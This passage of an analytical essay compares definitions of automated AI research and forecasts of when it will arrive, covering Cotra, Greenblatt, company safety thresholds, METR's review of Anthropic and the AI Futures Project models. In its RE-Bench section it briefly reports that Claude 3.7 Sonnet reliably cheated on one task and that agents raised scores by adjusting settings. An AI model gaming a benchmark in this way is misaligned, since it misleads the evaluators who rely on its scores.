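| Farming, using Cotra's rough estimate | Under 10 | 0 | None |
| Company A | 40 | 5 | Adequacy |
| Company B | 40 | 60 | Adequacy, parity |
| Company C | 40 | 80 | Adequacy, parity, 25% test |
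| Company D | 40 | 105 | All, including supremacy |
| Company E | 90 | 80 | Adequacy, 25% test |

Company B from the earlier example has reached parity, but it would lose 40% of its output without people, so it fails the 25% test.

Cotra describes the 25% test as somewhat beyond parity. That is true of Company C but not of Company E, where either workforce could do most of the work alone. Scarce compute could produce something like Company E, because if experiments are the main constraint, losing either workforce might not slow research much.

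Suppose people and AIs are interchangeable and progress is proportional to the square root of total labour, as in the CES formula with ρ at zero and equal weights for labour and compute. People could then supply 44% of the labour, and the company would lose only 25% of its progress without them, because the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75. The loss would be larger if people did things that AI couldn't. But someone who thinks compute severely limits research should still expect a company to pass the 25% test for "full automation" earlier than that name suggests.

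Parity also doesn't determine how much AI has sped up research. Company B's progress multiplier is 2.5, because its output is 100 with AI and 40 without. A company with the same output of 100 that produced 5 without AI and 6 without people would also be at parity, but its multiplier would be 20. Cotra expects that at parity there will effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, and that progress will accelerate massively. But when AI research first reaches parity, the AI workers together contribute about as much as the people do. A massive acceleration would have to come from how well the two groups complement each other, or from rapid improvement afterwards. Cotra does expect rapid improvement, with supremacy less than a year after parity.

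In early 2026 she thought AI research hadn't reached even adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, because agents can already work for long periods and give each other instructions, and tens of thousands of them might slowly achieve something over several years.

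How soon agents get stuck probably depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI can work on some software projects almost indefinitely if it keeps noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Mistakes are easier to spot when results are easy to check, so AI should reach adequacy sooner in well-tested software than in choosing research directions, where a wrong decision may take months to discover.

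Cotra also applies her three stages to AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment and power plants. She links this to self-sufficient AI, the most extreme removal test, in which every human dies and the AI systems have to maintain their hardware and keep growing their population. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never come. An AI company could automate all its research and still be far from self-sufficient, because it would depend on people to make its chips and run its power plants.

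### When human researchers become obsolete

In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project describes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as fully automating AI research, "making all human researchers obsolete". As with the automated coder (AC), a footnote gives a less demanding definition. A SAR must match the research taste of a staff of top researchers using 1% of the company's compute, and pass AC's coding test using 5%. The coding budget is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

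For research taste, the SAR standard is more demanding than parity because it compares the AI with a better staff than any company has. For coding, the SAR only has to match the company's existing coders working without AI. People could therefore still contribute in either area, for instance by catching errors that every copy of the AI makes. They become literally obsolete only at supremacy. This distinction won't matter much if AI improves quickly after the SAR arrives, but the footnote alone doesn't establish that people have nothing left to contribute.

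### Greenblatt's levels

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* removes only AIs, not people. It compares a company that has the AI with one limited to the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. A "3x AI" helps the company as much as making all its employees work three times as fast would. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and has a reasonable time, such as six months, to learn to use it.

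His levels are 3x AI, 10x AI, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and very generally superhuman AI, which he leaves vague. He guesses that a 3x AI would generally seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, though far more knowledgeable, and a 10x AI about as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company.

He measures labour so that people can agree on a level without first agreeing on how much compute limits research. To convert from labour to overall progress, he assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress. If compute weren't a constraint, a 3x AI would make progress 1.8 times as fast:

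(2/5 × 3) + 3/5 = 1.8

He then removes a quarter of the software speed-up to allow for limited compute. Before this deduction, the AI triples the pace of software progress, an increase of 2. Three quarters of that is 1.5, so software progress goes 2.5 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI, he estimates that overall progress goes 3.2 times as fast, which implies a deduction of about 39%. The deduction grows because compute constrains progress more as labour becomes more plentiful.

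One reader pointed out a problem with removing the AIs. Companies now use AI to generate training data and to judge the answers of models in training. Without it, they might be unable to train today's reasoning models, even if their employees worked twice as fast. An older model that played a small but essential part in training could then count as more than doubling the company's labour, which clearly isn't what Greenblatt meant.

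He replied that he meant only work that employees do or might otherwise do. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar exception for synthetic data in their progress multiplier. The reader then raised the opposite problem, that an AI might fall short of the level because it was mediocre at employees' usual work, yet be so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off rapid progress. The reader suggested also counting any AI that made overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast, though this would bring back the argument about compute that Greenblatt was trying to avoid.

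### Top-human-expert-dominating AI

The three main versions of TED-AI all describe an AI at or above the level of top human experts, but they differ on speed and cost.

| Version | What the AI has to do | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months' preparation | Any 10% of these jobs at once, on half the country's AI compute |
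| Greenblatt | Outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least twice as fast, at no more than five times the cost |
| Cotra | Outdo the leading expert in every field at ambitious long-term goals | Comparable time and cost |

The AI Futures Project's test looks easier to pass than its own description of TED-AI, which says the AI should be at least as good as top experts. Most people in remote jobs aren't top experts, so an AI could presumably replace them without being that good. Cotra's version may be the hardest, since the AI has to be better at physics than Einstein and at statecraft than Kissinger.

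Greenblatt originally required his TED-AI to cost half as much as a human expert. He dropped the requirement because AI that outperforms experts would probably push wages down and compute prices up until employers had little reason to prefer either. The AI's cost advantage could then disappear even though the AI was no worse. He suggests that forecasters could instead compare costs using the wages and compute prices they would expect if AI weren't automating labour. Any milestone that compares AI with people on price needs some adjustment like this, which the April wording of AC lacks.

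Greenblatt later wished he had included SAR as a level, and he thinks it probably falls below TED-AI. A TED-AI could automate AI research if cost didn't matter, but it also can't have any weakness relative to people, including poor vision. Cotra's forecasts in Planned Obsolescence follow the same order. For the end of 2026, she gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance, TED-AI 5% and self-sufficient AI 2.5%.

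The order could reverse if a TED-AI needed a lot of compute to run. The AI Futures Project lets a TED-AI use half of the country's AI compute, while a SAR has to do its research on 1% of one company's compute and its coding on 5%. An AI could therefore be as good as every top expert and still need too much compute to qualify as a SAR.

### Powerful AI

Anthropic expected what it calls "powerful AI", a term from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by early 2027. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

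This resembles the superhuman coder (SC) in that it specifies skill, speed and numbers. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt turned it into three tests of automation. The AI has to be able to:

- advance AI without human help, at a rate at least comparable to the rate with human labour;
- do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
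- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI doesn't have to do all this at once, though Greenblatt expects there would be enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of remote white-collar work in America. He places powerful AI halfway between a SAR and AI 2027's superhuman remote worker.

The result of the test for AI research depends on what "human labour" means. If it means people working without AI, Company B passes, 60 to 40. If it means people using AI as they normally would, Company B fails, because the AI would have to get close to 100 by itself. Greenblatt's phrase "fully or virtually fully automating" suggests the second, stricter reading.

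He also notes that an AI could match a Nobel Prize winner but lack the range of viewpoints in a large company, so it might be able to take over any single job but not all of them together. Removing the whole staff at once would reveal this, but replacing employees one at a time might not, because the remaining people would make up for what the AI missed.

### Testing without firing anyone

No company is likely to lay off its researchers to find out whether it has reached parity. Cotra points out that adequacy is especially hard to observe, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Greenblatt thought that AI company employees, at least, could fairly easily judge whether AI could automate AI research. But this may be true only well after the milestone, when the AI is so capable that the exact threshold no longer matters.

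Removing the AI is easier than removing the humans. A company can randomly assign tasks to engineers with and without AI and compare how long they take. Greenblatt suggests using such trials to measure how much AI speeds up research engineering. The trials don't measure the disruption from losing AI everywhere at once, when whole teams would have to reorganise.

The result also depends on how long the removal lasts. If the people left for a day, AI agents could continue with the tasks they already had, but over several months those tasks would run out and errors would build up. If the AI were removed, the first day might be chaotic, but over time people could relearn old skills and hire more staff. A short test would tend to make AI look more important relative to people than a long one. None of the definitions of AC or parity specifies how long the removal should last.

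Companies could also track indirect signs. Chan and colleagues propose the capital share of AI research spending, meaning the share spent on things like compute rather than on people. This share should rise as AI takes over more of the work, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments, so it can't measure how well the company would do without its staff.

The parts of the SC definition are easier to test separately. A company can time its best coder and an AI on the same tasks, then work out how many agents it could run on 5% of its chips. It doesn't have to remove any staff, and the result doesn't depend on whether its engineers have forgotten how to work without AI. But the chosen tasks may leave out some necessary part of the job, an omission that removing the people would expose.

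SC is also much more informative about what happens next, because a workforce 30 times as fast and 30 times as large should make research considerably faster. A company that met the December AC test exactly and then removed its human coders would go no faster than one without AI. Keeping them would make it faster, but the definition doesn't specify by how much. A forecaster with a date for AC therefore can't simply apply the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated for SC.

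## How AI companies define the milestone

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have their own definitions of automated AI research. Some are targets that the company hopes to reach by a certain date. Others are safety thresholds, capability levels at which the company has promised extra precautions. Most are easier to meet than the definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and some don't describe a researcher.

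### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself two deadlines. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

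OpenAI sets no minimum success rate in this definition and no limit on how much direction people may give. An AI that finished only some of its tasks and needed several corrections could arguably qualify.

The company says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", and it has published some of them. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

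This is consistent with the claim, because an intern works under direction, but it suggests that the direction matters a lot. A three-day task is three to six times as long as the tasks in that group, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. But the figure covers six months, so the agents in use by September may have needed less help.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the intern has taken over little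 of the work that requires research taste.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). It hasn't specified how skilled or fast the system must be, how many copies must run, or how much they can cost. An AI that matched the company's median researcher in skill, speed and cost might meet the target but would be far from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Forecasters therefore shouldn't read March 2028 as OpenAI's predicted date for a SAR.

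### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI sets its safety thresholds in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The published thresholds date from April 2025. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must tighten its security once a model reaches this level. A model with an intern's skills would be less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the test concerns the model's overall impact, so several copies per researcher could perhaps help as much as one good engineer.

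OpenAI's Critical level is for fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by causing a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace has to last for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

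The first test resembles the SAR definition but leaves out most of its requirements. OpenAI doesn't specify which scientists the agent has to surpass, and the agent could cost more than those scientists do. An agent could therefore pass this test well before a SAR arrives, because a SAR has to be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

The second test may come too late to be a useful warning. An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the test takes effect. At five times the 2024 pace, that much progress would take about seven months. OpenAI hasn't defined "several months", but if it means three, the figure is 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generational improvement, so a company that released smaller upgrades more often could appear to have sped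 up.

The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, but evaluators would need many tasks that each take skilled people two months. Success on those tasks also wouldn't show how much faster the company's research had become.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, had two AI research thresholds until version 3.0 replaced the earlier policy in February 2026. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

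Anthropic changed its AI research threshold again between its first two risk reports of 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update. The threshold is now the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

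A company could double its pace while people still did much of the work. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company's case for low risk overlooked this possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic's own assessments moved closer to the threshold over the following months:

- In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).
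- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing its tests) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post.
- The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
- In an amended filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports.

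According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was still evaluating the data when it made the filing and had not found that any of its current models had crossed the threshold.

METR then published the most thorough outside test so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, its researchers examined training data, compute use and results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

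METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. For AI alone to double it, the total would have to reach 2.25:

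1 + 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 2

That is well inside METR's range, so its estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

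The answer also depends on what Anthropic's pace is compared with. METR compares it with the company's past pace, whereas Anthropic, in its August statement, compared it with the pace of research done without AI at the same time. If good ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI would have slowed down, so METR's comparison understates what AI contributes. But METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look too large.

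The result also varies with the data and how they are analysed. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Some sceptics suspect that the real cause is Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but Anthropic could have sped up its research by giving its teams more chips for experiments. METR's 80% estimate is meant to allow for other causes, though outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

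### How the definitions compare with a SAR

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set two thresholds. One is for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other is for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI algorithms, at a comparable total cost.

The table compares these definitions with the SAR definition from AI 2027. A dash means that the company sets no requirement.

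| Definition | Skill | Autonomy | Speed | Number and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research intern | Well-defined tasks, some lasting a few days | Under human direction | – | – |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | Can advance deep learning and alignment | Under human supervision | – | – |
| OpenAI, High | As helpful as a strong mid-career engineer | Assistant | – | Equivalent to one per researcher |
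| OpenAI, Critical, first test | Superhuman research scientist | Full | – | – |
| OpenAI, Critical, second test | – | – | Progress at 5 times the 2024 pace for several months | – |
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Entry-level researcher | Full | – | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | – | – | Two years of progress in one | – |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | – | – | Progress substantially faster than in the past | – |
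| Google DeepMind, automation | Any team improving algorithms | Full | – | Comparable cost |
| SAR | The company's best researcher | Full | 30 times human speed | 30 per human researcher, on 5% of compute |

Google DeepMind's automation threshold is probably the closest to a SAR in breadth. An AI that could replace any of the teams it covers would need a wide range of expertise and considerable research taste. But it would only have to match those teams at roughly their cost, so it could arrive some time before AI that is 30 times as fast and as numerous.

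The research intern and OpenAI's High level could come even earlier, because neither requires AI to do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic's old threshold could also come earlier, because an entry-level researcher needs much less research taste than the best researcher.

Three of the thresholds measure how fast AI progresses, so their place in the sequence depends on what limits research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that growth in training compute drives about half of current progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate and algorithms improve m times as fast, overall AI progress is (1 + m)/2 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace then requires a progress multiplier (m) of 3, and a fivefold pace requires 9.

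Kokotajlo and Lifland use multipliers of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). By those figures, a company would cross Anthropic's threshold before it had an SC and pass OpenAI's fivefold test between SC and SAR. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so Anthropic may well cross its threshold without automating any researcher's entire job.

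Conversely, a company could have SARs but never reach five times the 2024 pace if scarce compute limited the speed-up to a factor of two, as in the most pessimistic case in Forethought's table. OpenAI's first test would cover this case, because a model that passes either test counts as Critical.

Leaving out cost makes sense for a safety threshold, because a company needs to know about a dangerous ability even if the AI is too expensive to use widely, and the cost may soon fall. For forecasters, though, the omission means that a company can announce the milestone long before automated researchers are cheap enough to change the pace of research.

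### Companies as judges of their own milestones

OpenAI and Anthropic both decide for themselves whether they have reached their milestones, and they have different incentives for targets than for thresholds. OpenAI gains prestige if it announces an automated intern on schedule, but it would have to stop development if it decided that a model had reached the Critical level. Because the definitions leave so much to judgement, even an honest company could be too quick to announce that it has met a target and too slow to recognise that a model has crossed a threshold.

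Companies can also fail to notice a significant acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that it hadn't always recognised one promptly and might miss one again. Its tests are also becoming less useful. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based evaluations.

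Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny than OpenAI on this question, at least in public. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the other evidence wasn't public, so readers couldn't judge it.

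Anthropic attached conditions to the access it gave reviewers. It could veto publication of an October review of a different part of the August report, or remove any passage from it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In the November assessment of acceleration, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them.

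Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of METR, which depends on AI companies for access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have provided free use of their models. METR contradicted Anthropic in both May and November, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't determined its conclusions.

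OpenAI has published a lot of data about its agents, but its claim to have an automated intern is still based on its own measurements. According to the critique of its Critical threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies adopt shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Even a verified perplexity score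 wouldn't establish how much research the underlying model could do.

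## How forecasting models turn a definition into a date

Forecasters extrapolate a quantity that has a trend and guess what its value will be when AI meets the definition. They can't extrapolate the definition itself, because nobody has measured "as good as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast" year by year. The AI Futures Project and its collaborators have built three models that turn a definition into a date in different ways. Each model uses the definition at only a few points, and other assumptions often change the date more.

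### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two methods that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. They ask how long it will take to grow to the horizon that a superhuman coder (SC) needs. If H₀ is the present horizon, H the required one and T the time per doubling, the wait is

T × log₂(H / H₀)

The forecasters set T, the doubling time for AI time horizons, at 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, though the 3.5-month figure came from few data points. Horizons are measured in working time, so a one-month horizon is 160 hours and a one-year horizon is 2,000 hours.

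The definition of SC affects the predicted date through H, the horizon an SC needs. Jurkovic thinks this is about 1.5 work-months, or 240 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 240 hours takes 9.9 doublings, or 3.7 years. Lifland thinks an SC needs a horizon of 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, which takes 16.3 doublings, or 6.1 years. Their results are 2.4 years apart even though they use the same definition, data and doubling time.

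The forecast then adds 4 months for the cost-and-speed gap and subtracts 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. With a March 2025 start, SC would arrive in early 2029 under Jurkovic's requirement and in mid-2031 under Lifland's.

Lifland thinks AI could automate large projects if it could fairly consistently do real coding tasks that take the best people six months. But METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways, mainly because they come with clearer feedback. The people METR timed were also competent but not the best, and they usually didn't know the code. When such people worked on problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as usual. Slow human times make an AI's horizon look longer than it would against experts. To account for both differences, Lifland raised his six months to ten years, with an 80% interval from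 one month to 1,200 years.

Jurkovic noticed that the people METR timed would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they also fail many of the longer tasks. AI might therefore outdo people at a lot of coding well before its horizon reaches a month. He expects that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. The definition of SC is stricter because it leaves no coding tasks for those colleagues, so a one-month horizon is probably too low a requirement for the milestone he was forecasting.

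Both forecasters require an SC to be 80% reliable. They reason that an AI with the same mix of skills as the human workforce would succeed slightly less than half the time by METR's method. Present AI's skills are much more uneven, so they might require over 90% from it. They chose 80% partly because METR already published figures at that level.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The calculation so far assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Lifland gave this a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to growth that is faster than exponential, or superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to the reverse. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

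T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

| Trend | Time to 1.5 work-months | Time to 10 work-years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| Constant doubling time | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.9 years | 14 years | 8.1 years |

When each doubling is faster than the last, the required horizon hardly matters. An unlimited number of doublings fits into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed this out in a mid-2025 critique of the model. The end date doesn't depend on the starting horizon either. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for SC was still 2035.

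Lifland and Jurkovic expected such a curve for two main reasons. Doublings seemed to have sped up since 2024, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, at least for people. titotal replied that a recent speed-up could be a one-off and would fit many other curves. There are also far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones for AI to learn from. A third argument, that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, actually counted against such a curve, because it meant that earlier models were older than their release dates suggested. In December 2025 the forecasters marked that argument as mistaken.

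titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than an exponential. They matched the past about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. METR's data alone therefore can't justify a 45% chance for one particular curve.

### Help from AI before the milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic then shorten their estimates of the time to SC, because AI would already be speeding up research before then. They assume that the progress multiplier rises from slightly above 1 to a median of 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) when SC arrives. They apply the multiplier only to algorithmic progress, which they count as half of all progress.

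According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median settings with a constant doubling time put SC in September 2028. Without AI's help, the calculation above gives mid-2031. The assumed help therefore makes the date almost three years earlier, a bigger change than switching between Lifland's required horizon and Jurkovic's would make.

Part of this was a coding error. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 at SC. The forecasters meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which starts at 0.1 and ends at 7.5. Halfway there, the multiplier should be

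1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

Their code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

The simulation made research go much too fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder (SC). When Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed this error in December 2025, they estimated that it had moved the model's median date for SC by about nine months.

titotal had found a symptom of it earlier. Running the speed-up formula backwards to 2022 gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. The intended formula can't go below 1, so it would have passed this test.

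### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which doesn't use a single number to represent every difference between METR's tasks and a coder's job. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks, such as making code run faster, that a program can score. The forecasters used five of them, leaving out one that models could succeed at by luck and one that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at.

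People who spent eight hours on a task had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic treat the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they think the best person would average. Lifland and FutureSearch's 80% interval for when AI would saturate the benchmark ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

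An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't a superhuman coder (SC). RE-Bench tasks last hours, involve only a few hundred lines of code, and let the AI check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore list further abilities that an SC needs, each added to the earlier requirements, and estimate how many months each step would take at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
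|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase size | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | The same without tests and from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
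| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Whatever else an SC needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These figures are medians in months, and FutureSearch's column combines two forecasters' estimates. The median of the total would be higher than the sum of the medians, because each estimate has a long tail of larger values. The simulation also correlates the estimates, so a run with one large gap tends to have others.

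The horizon gap is calculated as in the first method, but Lifland doesn't need a ten-year horizon here because the other rows cover what METR's tasks leave out. He guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. Reaching the first milestone would then take about five doublings of about three months each. The shorter target makes the result less sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve, but the result also depends on six more guesses.

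The forecasters disagree most about how much time to add for missing feedback. Jurkovic found that AI's success on messier METR tasks lagged behind its success on tidy ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. He thought AI that could handle huge codebases would already have closed much of the gap, and guessed 3 months. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. It also noted that part of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score improved. Agents that depend so heavily on a score could struggle without one, which makes FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months easier to defend.

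Lifland's estimate of 6 months is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of a range from 0.8 to 45 months. He got that range by multiplying three guessed ranges with a chatbot's help. FutureSearch's published reasons for its estimate for the unknowns repeat, word for word, its reasons for its estimate for missing feedback. Either someone pasted the wrong text, or FutureSearch counted part of the same difficulty twice.

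titotal thought the benchmark did almost no work in this method. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and it reached saturation in 2026. But they had assumed that the curve would level off at around 2. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit suggested that scores had nearly stopped rising. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5 at all. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway. It drew saturation dates from the intervals the forecasters had typed in, which Lifland described as informed by the curve.

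Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 bounty for them, but they didn't accept titotal's broader conclusion that forecasters shouldn't build elaborate models on so little data. Lifland thought a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters, and he and Kokotajlo challenged others to do better. titotal had declined to propose another model and recommended plans that would work whatever the date. They disagree mostly about what such a model is for. The gap table is useful as a record of how several informed people reason, but it adds very little evidence of its own about when AI will meet the definition.

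### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 and credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. Although the definition of SC stayed the same, his median for it moved 18 months later in the time-horizon model and 15 months later in the other.

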